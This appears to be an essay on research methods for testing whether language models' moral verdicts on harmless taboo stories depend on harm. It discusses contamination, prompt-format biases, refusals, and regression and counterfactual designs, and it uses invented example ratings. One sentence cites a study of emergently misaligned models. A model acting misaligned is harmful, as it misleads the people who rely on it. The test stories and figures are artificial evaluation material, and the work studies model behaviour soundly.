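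An invented custom shows how people form a new verdict. Verdicts about old taboos may work differently, so the researcher also needs stories about those acts in which only the harm varies. One group might read that the siblings Julie and Mark fell out for good the following year, and another that they were still close 30 years later, with their letters as evidence. The credulity check then shows whether the two versions changed what people believed. If they did, and both groups condemn the siblings equally, the verdict doesn't currently depend on the harm that the stories varied.

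The comparison has to be between the complete groups, including readers who didn't believe the happy version. Keeping only those who believed it would undo the benefit of random assignment. People who don't mind incest may find a happy ending easier to believe, in which case their mild verdicts would explain their belief, rather than the reverse.

It also matters which harm a researcher varies. Guglielmo describes an experiment by Fiery Cushman about Jenny, who is welding in a sculpture class. Cushman separately varied whether Jenny wanted to burn her partner, whether she believed she would, and whether her partner got burned. Jenny's wishes and beliefs affected how wrong people thought her action was. The burn itself made almost no difference to that, though it did affect how much people blamed her. A researcher who changes only the outcome of a story could therefore conclude that harm is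 irrelevant to wrongness, even though people are judging the harm that the agent expected. For Julie and Mark, a researcher who uses the letters should also change what the siblings had reason to expect that night.

Asking about harm after the verdict can't replace any of this. A student who condemns Julie and Mark and then says that they will suffer gives the answer that all three accounts predict. Asking about harm first doesn't solve the problem, because she may have silently condemned them as soon as she read that they were brother and sister. Pratt and colleagues asked their questions in random order, which evens out the influence of one answer on the next. But they could draw a causal conclusion only because they also randomized what the doctor told Jordan.

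## Asking a language model both questions

A researcher can ask a language model for its verdict on Julie and Mark in one conversation and ask about harm in another. Neither answer can influence the other, because no text carries over between conversations unless the developer has added a memory feature. Psychologists can get this separation only by asking different people, since a student who has just condemned Julie and Mark still has that verdict in mind when asked about harm.

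But testing a language model raises problems that rarely arise with students. The model's training text may include the story and the debate about it, and a change as small as relabelling the possible answers can reverse the model's reply.

### Choosing stories that the model has not met

Textbooks, lecture notes and blogs retell the story of Julie and Mark, usually with Haidt's interpretation. A model can learn from them that the standard answer is "harmless but wrong". If it then gives that answer, the researcher learns more about the psychology literature than about how the model assesses a new case.

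Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, looked for contamination, the presence of test material in the training text, in four well-known questionnaires, including one based on moral foundations theory. They deleted the most informative word from each questionnaire item and asked 21 models to supply it. The models succeeded 39% of the time on average, and GPT-5 79%. In another test, they named a score and asked for the answer that would produce it. GPT-5 missed by 0.1 points on average, while random answers would miss by about two points.

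Some of their other evidence is weaker. The models identified the trait behind each item almost perfectly (an average score of 0.94 out of 1), but someone who had never seen the questionnaires could often do the same, since an item about being reserved, for example, is plainly about extraversion. When the models had to produce an item from its number alone, their versions were on average no closer to the original than a short definition of the trait was (similarity of 0.31, against 0.32 for the definition).

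A researcher can run similar checks on a harmless-taboo case by giving the model the first two sentences and asking it to continue, or by asking which study the story comes from. If the model can do either, the story is familiar to it. A model that can do neither may still have been trained on the story, and training text can affect a model's answers even when the model can't reproduce it.

Writing new stories is safer. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) describes a way to do this in bulk, by filling in a fixed causal structure with new details. The stories included only mild harms, because earlier work had found that severe harm can hide the effect of everything else. The researchers collected separate ratings of whether an action was permissible and whether the agent intended the bad outcome. On both questions, ratings from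 GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 correlated positively with people's ratings.

New stories can also be too easy. MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence* summarises a 2025 study by Kilov and colleagues in which models generally did better than non-experts on published ethical vignettes. When the researchers hid the morally relevant facts among irrelevant ones and removed loaded language, several models did significantly worse than people. A story that mentions only contraception, secrecy and the absence of regret shows the model which considerations matter, so a better one would also include irrelevant details, such as the weather and what was for dinner.

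A taboo story needs companions that differ from it in harm, in wrongness, or in both. One set might look like this:

| Story | Expected harm answer | Expected verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ines makes a cushion from the fur of her cat, which died of old age | No one was hurt | Disputed |
| Ines makes a cushion from an old jumper | No one was hurt | Not wrong |
| Ines kills her neighbour's cat and makes a cushion from its fur | Someone was hurt | Wrong |
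| A vet amputates the leg of Ines's cat to save its life | Someone was hurt | Not wrong |

If a model gives unexpected answers about the jumper or the neighbour's cat, something is wrong with the questions or with how the researcher reads the replies. The researcher should also check that the model classifies the first story as a taboo, because the researcher can learn little from an answer of "not wrong" if the model has missed what people object to. In *MM-MoralBench* (2024), a test of models that take images as well as text, most models performed worst on violations of sanctity, which people rated as the most wrong.

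### Deciding whose verdict to ask for

Three questions about Ines and her cat look almost interchangeable:

- Is it wrong?
- Do you think it is wrong?
- Would most people say it is wrong?

The last question asks for a prediction about people, and a survey could test it. A model could correctly answer "yes" to it and "no" to the other two. "Is it wrong?" doesn't specify whose standards to apply, and the model may respond that some people object and others don't. "Do you think it is wrong?" asks for the assistant's own verdict, but it can also prompt a disclaimer. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026), the models sometimes declined with a statement that began "As an AI, I do not have personal feelings".

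Researchers have used all these approaches, which measure different things. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) uses the personal version, with a prompt asking how well each statement "describes you or your opinions". PsyPost reports on a study in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o estimated how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer moral questions, with ten repetitions of each. A hybrid prompt tells the model to act as a participant in an experiment, so its answer is a guess about what such a person would say. The preprint *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making* describes using this prompt alongside one that asked for advice.

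Models are not especially good at the public-opinion question either. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study that compared the predictions of two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, with the average ratings of 940 people. The predictions correlated highly with the ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of 60 situations. One model used only nine different scores and the other used 16, whereas the human averages had 57 different values. A model can give the same score to acts that people judge very differently and still produce a high correlation, as long as it separates the good acts from the bad ones.

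To find out whether a model's "own" verdict is just a report of public opinion, a researcher can ask the personal question and the public one about many stories, in separate conversations. If the two answers match on every story, the researcher can't tell a verdict from a report. If they differ, the personal answer is more than a report, although it may still come from a rule learned in post-training. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) gives some reason to expect differences. Models' answers to a moral foundations survey differed from those of a nationally representative sample, and the more capable models differed more. If models were only reporting average opinion, the more capable ones should have come closer to it.

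The verdict question and the harm question have to be about the same party's opinion. If a researcher asks "Is it wrong?" and "Will anyone be hurt?", the model may answer the first with what most people think of cat-fur cushions and the second with what the story implies about Ines. Together the answers would read as "harmless but wrong", even though they don't express a single view. Asking "Do you think it is wrong?" and "Do you think anyone will be hurt?" makes this mismatch less likely. The researcher can also ask both questions about what most people think, as a comparison.

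Details about the user can affect the verdict too. *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (2026) reports that ratings from two small models, gpt-4.1-mini and gemini-2.5-flash-lite, depended on who the user claimed to be. The prompt should leave out details about the user, and any memory feature should be off.

### Answers that come from the format

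A bias towards one word can look like a moral position. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). The models tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas even when the researchers reworded the question so that "no" meant recommending the opposite course. People's recommendations stayed fairly stable. An earlier version of the study reported GPT-4o as an exception to the models' tendency.

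In a two-part test, this bias can produce or conceal a dissociation, depending on how the researcher phrases the questions. The table shows how the researcher would interpret two answers of "no".

| Harm question | Verdict question | Meaning of "no" and "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Was anyone hurt? | Was it OK? | Harmless but wrong |
| Was anyone hurt? | Was it wrong? | Harmless and not wrong |
| Was everyone unharmed? | Was it OK? | Harmful and wrong |
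| Was everyone unharmed? | Was it wrong? | Harmful but not wrong |

A program that answered "no" to every question would look like a dumbfounded student under the first pair, which is close to how Haidt's group phrased its questions, and like a strict believer in the harm principle under the second. Using all four pairs equally often corrects for this.

Cheung and colleagues traced the bias to post-training. They compared versions of Llama 3.1 and found it in the chatbot version, but not in the version trained only to predict text. *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (2026) argues that such results don't reflect a shift in moral judgement. The two claims are compatible, because post-training could create a habit about answer words while leaving the model's moral leanings alone. The 2026 paper describes the habit with a formula:

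$$P = \sigma\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right)$$

Here P is the probability of an answer, θ is the model's leaning on the dilemma, and m is how far the framing pushes the answer. The plus sign applies to one framing and the minus sign to its reverse. s controls how sharply the leaning turns into a definite answer, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For example, if a model condemns Ines in 90% of replies under one framing and 40% under the reverse, the formula estimates that it would condemn her in about 71% of replies if the framing didn't push it either way. This is close to the simple average of 65%. A researcher who had used only the first framing would have been wrong by about 20 points, and one who had used only the reverse by about 30.

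Labels and layout also affect a model's answers. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) used dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups. They varied the prompt without changing the dilemma's content and counted how often the answer changed.

| Change to the prompt | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
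|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Case 1" and "Case 2" become "(A)" and "(B)" | 53% | 38% | 36% | 20% |
| The two labels trade places | 65% | 10% | 39% | 37% |
| The two scenarios trade places | 52% | 78% | 43% | 19% |
| The instruction ends in a question mark | 69% | 9% | 30% | 11% |
| "Better for autonomous driving" becomes "better for you" | 14% | 11% | 36% | 14% |

These figures somewhat overstate the effect of the changes. Some answers would have changed by chance even if the prompt had stayed the same, and none of Oh and Demberg's variants repeats the original prompt to measure this. The models also date from 2023 and 2024, and the largest was usually the most consistent. But random variation can't explain why two versions of another model, OLMo, chose "Case 2" in 99% and 96% of dilemmas.

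A habit like this can be mistaken for a set of values. Oh and Demberg checked an earlier study by Takemoto, in which the program that wrote the dilemmas had put the pet-sparing option under "Case 1" about three times in four. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore seem to prefer pets to people. A two-part test would have the same problem if "wrong" were always the first option and "someone was hurt" always the second.

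The models in Oh and Demberg's study were accurate and stable when one option was clearly right. Formatting is more likely to change the answer when the model doesn't strongly favour either option, as may happen with a taboo act that hurts nobody. Stable answers about the neighbour's cat therefore don't guarantee stable answers about the cushion.

### Collecting and counting the replies

For each story, the procedure could run as follows.

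1. Ask only for the verdict, each time in a new conversation, using every combination of wording and answer order.
2. Ask only about expected harm, in the same way, and then only about risk.
3. In a further set of conversations, ask for the verdict and then about harm.
4. In another set, ask about harm and then for the verdict.
5. Send every prompt many times.
6. Sort the replies into condemnations, approvals, refusals, and answers that only describe what others think.

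Steps 3 and 4 measure how much the first answer influences the second. A model's first answer becomes part of the text it uses to predict the second, and in human writing people seldom contradict themselves from one sentence to the next. Suppose the model predicts harm from the cushion in 20% of replies when asked about harm alone, but in 55% when asked for a verdict first. Asking for the verdict would then account for most of the harm predictions, and a study that always asked both questions together would report agreement between the answers that its own procedure had produced.

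Asking for the moral verdict and the harm assessment in separate conversations doesn't always keep them independent. Many recent models produce reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning may list possible victims even when the model is asked only for a verdict. Some models let the researcher switch the reasoning off. Running the test with and without it shows whether the verdict depends on it.

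The number of repetitions determines how precise the percentages are. If 16 of 20 replies condemn Ines, a 95% confidence interval for how often the model condemns her runs from about 58% to 92%. With 80 of 100, it runs from 71% to 87%. The study of generated dilemmas used 20 replies per prompt for GPT-4 and five for Claude 2.1. More replies give a better estimate of how the model responds to one prompt, but finding out whether it would respond the same way to another taboo requires more stories.

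Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, worked out how to combine replies to different wordings. They put each of 1,367 scenarios to 28 models in six forms, using three templates with two answer orders each. They averaged the probability of each choice over the six forms. To explain the average, they also measured the model's uncertainty within a single form and its consistency across the forms.

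Both measures are necessary because a model can average 50% in two ways. It may condemn Ines in half of its replies however the question is worded, which indicates uncertainty about Ines. Or it may always condemn her when the options are "(A)" and "(B)" and never when they are "yes" and "no". Its answers are then consistent within each wording, but it has no stable verdict to compare with its harm answer. Scherrer and colleagues found models whose uncertainty came from the wording even in scenarios with an obvious right answer, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian.

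Refusals can distort the results more than any of this. In Oh and Demberg's replication of the earlier study, only about 80% of Llama 2's replies chose one of the cases. Oh and Demberg excluded the rest of the replies, and in some later prompts they forbade the model to begin with "I", so that it couldn't open with "I cannot choose". *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* used a follow-up prompt with an instruction to pick one of the options. Both instructions produce more answers, but those answers are responses to a different prompt, so the researcher should record the original refusal next to each one.

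Suppose 100 replies about Ines contain 30 condemnations, 10 approvals and 60 refusals. The model condemns her in 30% of all replies, or in 75% of the replies that contain a verdict. If the researcher counts refusals as disapproval, the figure is 90%. Any of these could be reported as the condemnation rate, so the researcher has to give all three counts. The researcher should also give the counts for the harm question, which may draw far fewer refusals because it doesn't ask the model to take a moral position.

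### Two tests with different results

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, followed several of these steps. They gave short moral stories to open models from three families, Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3, and tested some of the models both with and without reasoning. One story closely resembled the 1993 story about the family dog. Each model rated its agreement with five statements about each story, concerning wrongness, punishment, harm, consequences and whether it would do the same. Each statement had its own prompt, and the answer options appeared in both orders.

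Tak and colleagues averaged wrongness and punishment into a condemnation score, and harm and consequences into a harm score. The two scores were positively correlated in every model family, most clearly among stories with a lot of harm. They also pushed the models towards disgust, either by describing the feeling in the prompt or by altering the numbers inside the model as it ran. Condemnation scores rose, and they were still higher for stories with higher harm scores.

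The preprint *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* reports almost the opposite. It covers GPT-4o and o1-preview, both from 2024, and GPT-5. In Study 1, the models judged taboo acts that hurt nobody. The measures resemble those of the 1993 interviews: wrongness, harm, whether the act was bothersome, and whether someone should prevent it. How bothersome an act seemed predicted how wrong the models called it, but perceived harm did not. The abstract gives only the direction of these results, without sample sizes or coefficients, so their strength is unclear.

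The two findings can both be true, because they come from different sets of stories. Tak and colleagues mixed stories about cruelty, cheating and purity, in which the amount of harm varies widely. The preprint used only harmless acts. Harm ratings that hardly vary can't predict anything. Invented ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 show how much this matters.

| Stories | Harm ratings | Wrongness ratings |
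|---|---|---|
| Four harmless taboos | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 2, 6, 3, 5 |
| Two assaults | 6, 7 | 6, 7 |
| Two everyday acts | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The correlation between harm and wrongness is exactly zero among the four taboos and 0.72 across all eight stories, even though the imaginary model's verdicts are the same in both calculations. So a positive correlation over a mixed set is weak evidence about taboo acts, and the lack of a correlation among harmless acts is weak evidence that harm plays no part in verdicts generally. Tak and colleagues could provide better evidence about taboo acts by reporting the correlation for their purity stories alone.

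Bother's role in the preprint is also hard to interpret. The abstract describes bother as an analogue of an emotional reaction. For a model, though, "this would bother me" is another piece of text, and people who write that an act is wrong often also write that it bothers them. The correlation may exist because both statements express the same disapproval, as may have happened with the disgust ratings in Stanley's experiments. The models may also be reproducing the similar claim about bother that Haidt and colleagues made in 1993.

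According to the abstract, the findings demonstrate that the structure of moral intuition can emerge "from linguistic data alone". Study 1 can't establish this, because all three models had been through post-training. A model trained only to predict text would be a better test. The comparison with people is also imprecise. The models were slightly more lenient than "typical human cohorts", but adults in the 1993 interviews called between 40% and 91% of the taboo acts wrong, depending on the group. A model that condemned 65% would be more lenient than one group and harsher than another.

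In Study 2, GPT-5 consistently condemned the taboo acts but often helped when a user asked for assistance with them. It always refused in a control scenario where the user openly stated a malicious purpose. The abstract presents GPT-5's help with acts it condemned as a failure to turn moral judgement into action.

It may also be what OpenAI intended. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* explains that the company trained GPT-5 to be as helpful as possible within safety limits, and that whether help is harmful can depend on the user's apparent intent. A model trained this way should help someone cook a dog that is already dead, whatever verdict it gives on the meal. Many people behave similarly, such as a librarian who fetches a book despite disapproving of it.

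On that reading, GPT-5's refusals depend on harm even though its verdicts in Study 1 did not. The control scenario can't confirm this, because a malicious request usually involves both a bad motive and a likely victim. Two more requests would separate motive from harm, one from a well-meaning user whose plan will hurt somebody and one from a spiteful user whose plan can't hurt anybody. There is little other evidence. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) found no sign that the gap between a model's judgement and its action depends on harm, but the experiment could reliably detect only a large effect.

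## Changing the facts about harm to see whether the verdict moves

Suppose a model calls one act harmful and wrong, and another harmless and fine. It gives its harm judgments and moral verdicts in separate conversations, and rewording the questions doesn't change them. The verdicts match the harm judgments, but the model may have learned both from the same human texts, without using its judgment of harm to reach the verdict.

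*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the facsimile problem, the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral case or reproducing patterns from its training text. The term comes from a roadmap for testing moral competence that Julia Haas and colleagues published in *Nature*. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, they propose that researchers write new questions and add or remove details, some that matter morally and some that don't. For instance, a lie to a spouse can be excusable if it hides plans for a surprise party, but the day of the week makes no moral difference.

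Few researchers have tested whether a model's moral verdict changes when the facts about harm change. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar observe in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgements.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* that a close match between a model's moral ratings and people's can mean very little. They took 30 scenarios from a set of 464 on which GPT-3.5's moral ratings had correlated at 0.95 with people's. They changed a few words in each, sometimes only a single letter, so that the meaning changed but most of the text didn't. Four models rated both versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), while 374 Americans each rated one version or the other. According to the instructions, any strange words were not errors.

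| Original act | Reworded act | People's ratings | GPT-4o-mini's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaking a crying baby until it suffers brain damage | Shaking a baby doll until its battery dies | −3.49, then −1.62 | −4.00, then −3.46 |
| Lashing a pony with a whip | Lashing a pony with a blade of grass | −1.96, then −1.10 | −3.58, then −3.56 |
| Leaving children in a car for two hours on a hot day | Leaving them for two seconds | −3.35, then −1.87 | −3.90, then −3.65 |
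| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | Cutting it off to shave him | −2.94, then 0.48 | −3.90, then −3.82 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | Setting traps to kill rats | −2.78, then 1.24 | −3.96, then −1.59 |

Each model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or more on the original scenarios, but at between 0.46 and 0.64 on the reworded ones. People's ratings changed by 2.20 points on average, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini and 1.18 for Llama 3.1 70B.

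Using a blade of grass for the lashing removes nearly all the harm but keeps the cruel wording, and GPT-4o-mini's verdict hardly changed. But Schröder and colleagues didn't ask about harm, so the model may have missed that grass doesn't hurt, or recognized this and condemned the lashing anyway. These models are also old, and GPT-4o-mini is small. The experiment shows that a model can match human verdicts almost perfectly while ignoring the facts that people's verdicts depend on, but it doesn't show that current models do so.

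Changing several facts at once makes it hard to tell which one moved the verdict. *Moral evaluations* (Moore and Gottlieb, on a Stanford course page) describes an infertile man whose father agrees to help the man's wife conceive. In one version, the father insists on sex with her and asks her to hide it from her husband. In the other, he donates sperm through a licensed clinic with everyone's consent. A model that condemns both versions may be matching the words to stories about incest. A model that condemns only the first could be responding to the sex, the deception, the pressure on the wife or the injury to the husband, since all four differ between the versions.

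### Crossing harm with taboo

To separate the effects of harm and taboo on a moral verdict, a researcher needs stories with both, with only harm, with only taboo, and with neither. All four can be versions of one story about Ines, who made a cushion from the fur of her dead cat.

| | No one is hurt | Someone is hurt |
|---|---|---|
| **No taboo** | Ines makes a cushion from an old jumper. | She makes it from an old jumper, and colours it with a dye that she knows will give her flatmate a painful rash. |
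| **Taboo** | Ines makes a cushion from the fur of her cat, which died of old age. | She makes it from the cat's fur, and colours it with the same dye. |

Both rows describe the same harm with the same sentence. Standard test stories don't have this structure. Those that Kirgis gave to models include a boy who laughs at an amputee and a man who has sex with a frozen chicken before cooking it. The boy's act is cruel and the man's is taboo, but no story adds a victim to the chicken case. Another story in that set, about someone who refuses to replace an old rotary phone, is a useful addition to the design because the behavior is odd but neither harmful nor taboo. If a model condemned it too, the researcher would suspect that the model was reacting to strangeness.

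*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) generates stories in bulk from a related grid, which crosses the type of moral concern with the social setting. It tests whether a model identifies the same moral features after changes that shouldn't matter, rather than whether its answers are correct. A model that graded answers for correctness would itself need the competence being tested. The four stories about Ines avoid this problem in the same way, since we can see whether the dye changes the verdict without deciding whether the fur cushion is wrong.

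### A worked example with two models

The numbers in this example are invented. Two models, A and B, rate each act's harmfulness (H) and wrongness (W) from 0 to 100. Their ratings agree for the two ordinary acts. For making a cushion from the cat, their wrongness ratings agree but their harmfulness ratings differ.

| Story | H | W |
|---|---|---|
| Jumper, no one hurt (both models) | 5 | 5 |
| Jumper with the dye (both models) | 70 | 65 |
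| Cat's fur, no one hurt (model A) | 10 | 60 |
| Cat's fur, no one hurt (model B) | 65 | 60 |

Between the two ordinary acts, the wrongness rating W rises by 60 points and the harm rating H by 65, or 0.92 points of wrongness per point of harm. Both models rate the fur cushion 55 points more wrong than the plain one. Model A rates it only 5 points more harmful, which at the rate for the ordinary acts would add about 5 points of wrongness (0.92 × 5), so the other 50 points need another explanation. Model B rates it 60 points more harmful, which would add about 55 points of wrongness, so harm could account for the whole difference.

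A regression expresses the same calculation as an equation:

$$W = a + bH + cT$$

T is 1 for a taboo act and 0 for any other. The constant a is the wrongness of a non-taboo act with no harm, b is the increase in wrongness for each point of harm, and c is the extra wrongness of a taboo act at a given level of harm. For both models, a is about 0.4 and b is 0.92, but c is about 50 for model A and about zero for model B.

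With only three stories for each model, the equation fits perfectly whether or not it is the right one. The fourth story, with both the fur and the dye, can expose a problem. If model A rates that story's harm at 70, the equation predicts a wrongness of 115 on a scale that ends at 100. The model's actual answer would have to be lower, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that harm matters less when an act is taboo. Using milder harms and taboos leaves the verdict room to rise. The researcher can then add a term, *dHT*, that allows the effect of harm to differ between taboo and ordinary acts.

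A real study would use dozens of stories of each kind and include the repeated replies to each one. More stories would make the estimates of b and c more precise, but they wouldn't make b a measure of the effect of harm on the verdict.

### Why the slope is not yet an effect

A program could set its verdict from the topic alone and then give nearly the same number as its harm answer. In a regression over its answers, b would be close to 1 and c close to zero, as they are for model B, even though no fact about harm could change its verdict. This is because H is one of the program's own answers, and the program can base that answer on its verdict.

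The harm answer and the verdict can also rise together because of something else in the stories. Harmful acts tend to be spiteful, violent or dishonest as well, and a model may condemn them for those qualities. If a researcher only asks a model to rate harm and wrongness, a correlation between the ratings is compatible with the harm-first, verdict-first and common-cause accounts, just as it is for people.

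Measuring H carelessly can mislead in the other direction. If the harm answers vary at random, the regression underestimates b, the effect of harm on the verdict. If the taboo stories also contain more harm than the ordinary ones, the regression attributes some of the missing effect to c, the effect of taboo. Taboo can then appear to have a separate effect on a model's verdicts even when they depend only on harm.

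To estimate an effect, the researcher has to change the harm in the story. Language models make this easier than people do, because the same model can judge both versions without remembering the first. The researcher can then divide the change in the verdict by the change in the harm answer:

$$b_{\text{test}} = \frac{W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}}}{H_{\text{after}} - H_{\text{before}}}$$

If model B's replies about the fur cushion include a prediction that it will spread disease, the researcher can add a sentence stating that a laboratory sterilised the fur. If H then falls from 65 to 15 and W from 60 to 20, the ratio of the fall in W to the fall in H is 0.8, which is close to the original slope. If H falls by the same amount but W falls only to 56, the ratio is 0.08, and the predicted disease can explain very little of the verdict. This calculation assumes that the new sentence affects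 the verdict only through harm. But someone who has fur sterilised is also careful and considerate, and a model might judge her less harshly for that.

### What remains open for each model

Model A's answers resemble those of the students who called an act harmless but wrong, and there are at least three possible explanations. The model may be applying a principle other than harm, such as respect for dead animals. It may be reporting a social norm, even though the question asked for its own view. Or post-training may have taught it to disapprove of anything that resembles the mistreatment of animals.

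Each explanation suggests a different change to the story:

- **Another principle.** Ines collects the fur from the cat's brush while the cat is alive. If the verdict drops, using the body of a dead animal was probably what mattered.
- **A norm.** Ines lives in a country where most families keep a pet's fur in this way. A drop here suggests that the verdict follows custom. It isn't proof, because custom can also change what an act expresses, and a person with firm principles could reasonably take that into account.
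- **Trained caution.** A vet shaves a dead cat to find out why it died. The words are close to those of the original story, but few people would object. If the model condemns the vet too, it is probably reacting to the words. Where the developer has released a version without post-training, the researcher can also compare the two.

More than one explanation can be true, and model A's low harm answer is also open to question. The story contains no mention of anyone being hurt, so an H of 10 may show only that the model read it correctly.

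The main question about model B is whether it condemns the cushion because it believes there is harm, or asserts harm because it condemns the cushion. Adding the sentence about the laboratory and asking both questions again can help answer this, if the researcher looks at both answers.

| Harm answer | Verdict | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Softens | The verdict depended on that harm, or on something else that the sentence changed. |
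| Falls | Stays the same | The verdict did not depend on that harm. |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The model ignored the sentence or found another harm, so the test failed. |
| Stays the same | Softens | The sentence affected the verdict in some other way. |

A model that names a new harm when one is ruled out resembles the interview participants who kept looking for victims. Once the scenario says the fur is sterile, model B may predict that Ines's daughter will be upset. The researcher can add that the daughter knows about the cushion and likes it, then ask again. If the model keeps naming new victims and its verdict never changes, the verdict is probably producing the answers about harm. A single replacement harm is weaker evidence, because an act can have several real risks.

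The opposite test adds harm without taboo language. The researcher writes that the dye will give Ines's flatmate a rash, not that Ines "desecrates" the cat or leaves "filth" on the sofa. If W rises in both the jumper story and the fur story, the model's verdicts respond to harm in each. This can be true of model A too, because a verdict may respond to added harm and still depend mostly on something else. People who think lying is wrong in itself, for example, will condemn a lie more if it ruins somebody.

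Any extra sentence might change the verdict, so the test also needs a version with an irrelevant one, such as "Ines made the cushion on a Tuesday." The effect of removing the harm is then

$$W_{\text{harm removed}} - W_{\text{irrelevant sentence}}$$

Both stories in this comparison have text of the same length added in the same place, so the effect of adding any text at all should largely cancel out. Several recent studies indicate how large that effect can be.

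### How much verdicts move when nothing relevant changes

The largest set of such comparisons comes from van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They collected 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a quarrel and ask who was at fault. A separate model rewrote each post in 11 ways. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B then made 129,156 judgements in total, each assigning fault to the writer, the other party, both or neither, or marking the post as needing more information. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that all preserved the central conflict.

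| Change | Verdicts that differed from the original |
|---|---|
| Removing a sentence, changing a trivial detail or adding an irrelevant one | 7.5% |
| Adding a short cue meant to persuade | 10.8% |
| Retelling the post in the first person without the forum's language | 21.3% |
| Retelling it in the third person without the forum's language | 27.3% |
| Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
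| Moving the instructions to the system prompt, a separate message that sets up the model | 22.5% |
| Giving no instructions | 55% |

The last three rows come from a smaller test with 100 unaltered posts. The final figure also depends on a second model, which converted free-form advice into one of the five verdicts.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the trivial edits had no more effect than the models' ordinary inconsistency. When they submitted the original posts three times, an average of 8.3% received different verdicts, ranging from 4% to 13% depending on the model. But the 8.3% includes every post where any one of the three replies differed from the others, while the 7.5% for the trivial edits comes from comparing a single new reply with the most common earlier verdict, which leaves fewer chances for a difference. Measured the same way as the edits, ordinary inconsistency would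 be roughly 3% to 5.5%, so the trivial edits probably did change a few verdicts.

Their other main conclusion, that models are sensitive to narrative perspective, also needs some qualification. The original posts were already in the first person. Retelling them in the first person, with the forum's language changed and "Am I at fault?" as the closing question, altered about a fifth of the verdicts. Changing to the third person added only six percentage points. Most of the effect may therefore come from removing the signs that the text belongs to a forum with its own conventions for assigning blame.

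When changing the harm in the cushion case, the researcher should keep the narrator, question and genre the same. If the version with sterile fur also reads more like a police report than the original does, a change in 20% of verdicts would not be surprising.

Sentences that seem to add little can also change the verdict. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink Earl Grey, because caffeine gives her severe anxiety. Three of the four models said that nobody was at fault. When "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced his closing question, three of the four blamed him. Across all the posts, such self-justification increased blame for the writer by 1.9 points, although van Nuenen and Sachdeva had intended it to reduce blame. An admission that the writer had reacted this way before also made blame more likely. The models may have been responding reasonably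 to new evidence or reacting to the tone of a confession, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

Verdicts that nobody was at fault changed most often, in 54% of cases, compared with 9% for verdicts that blamed the other party. The posts are about quarrels, so the percentages may not apply to taboos. The results still suggest that the control sentence has to go into every story, because a control that has no effect on a clear case may well affect a disputed one.

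### Unpleasant passages and small models

An irrelevant passage can also push verdicts in a particular direction. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short texts in front of moral questions. The texts described something pleasant, such as a picnic, something neutral, or something unpleasant, such as a foul smell. Some of the models were also shown images. In similar experiments on people, exposure to bad smells did not reliably make their judgments harsher.

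Unpleasant passages did affect some of the models. When Shaw and colleagues asked whether everyday acts were wrong, Qwen3 4B was over 20 points more likely to answer "It's wrong" with an unpleasant passage than with no passage, and over 15 points more likely than with a neutral one. A cushion story that dwells on matted fur and the smell of the dead cat could produce a similar rise, even though those details don't change anyone's welfare.

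The shift of over 30% that Shaw and colleagues report in their abstract is a weaker result. It comes from Llama 3.2 3B, which had to choose between following and breaking a moral rule in scenarios with a clear right answer. Every kind of passage, even the pleasant ones, made that model follow the rule less often. The difference between unpleasant and neutral passages was at most a little over 10 points for any model, so most of Llama's drop came from having extra text in the prompt.

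GPT-4.1 was the only large model in the study. Its verdicts on other people's acts did not change significantly in either test that measured them. The effect may therefore be mostly a weakness of small models, though four models are too few to establish that.

### How much verdicts move when something relevant changes

A model could pass every control even if its verdicts don't depend on harm, so the researcher also needs to know how strongly verdicts respond to changes that should matter. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested this with 22 models and 302 dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule. They added a reason to break the rule, for example by spelling out the harm this would prevent, describing the victims' screams, or turning anonymous hostages into the reader's family.

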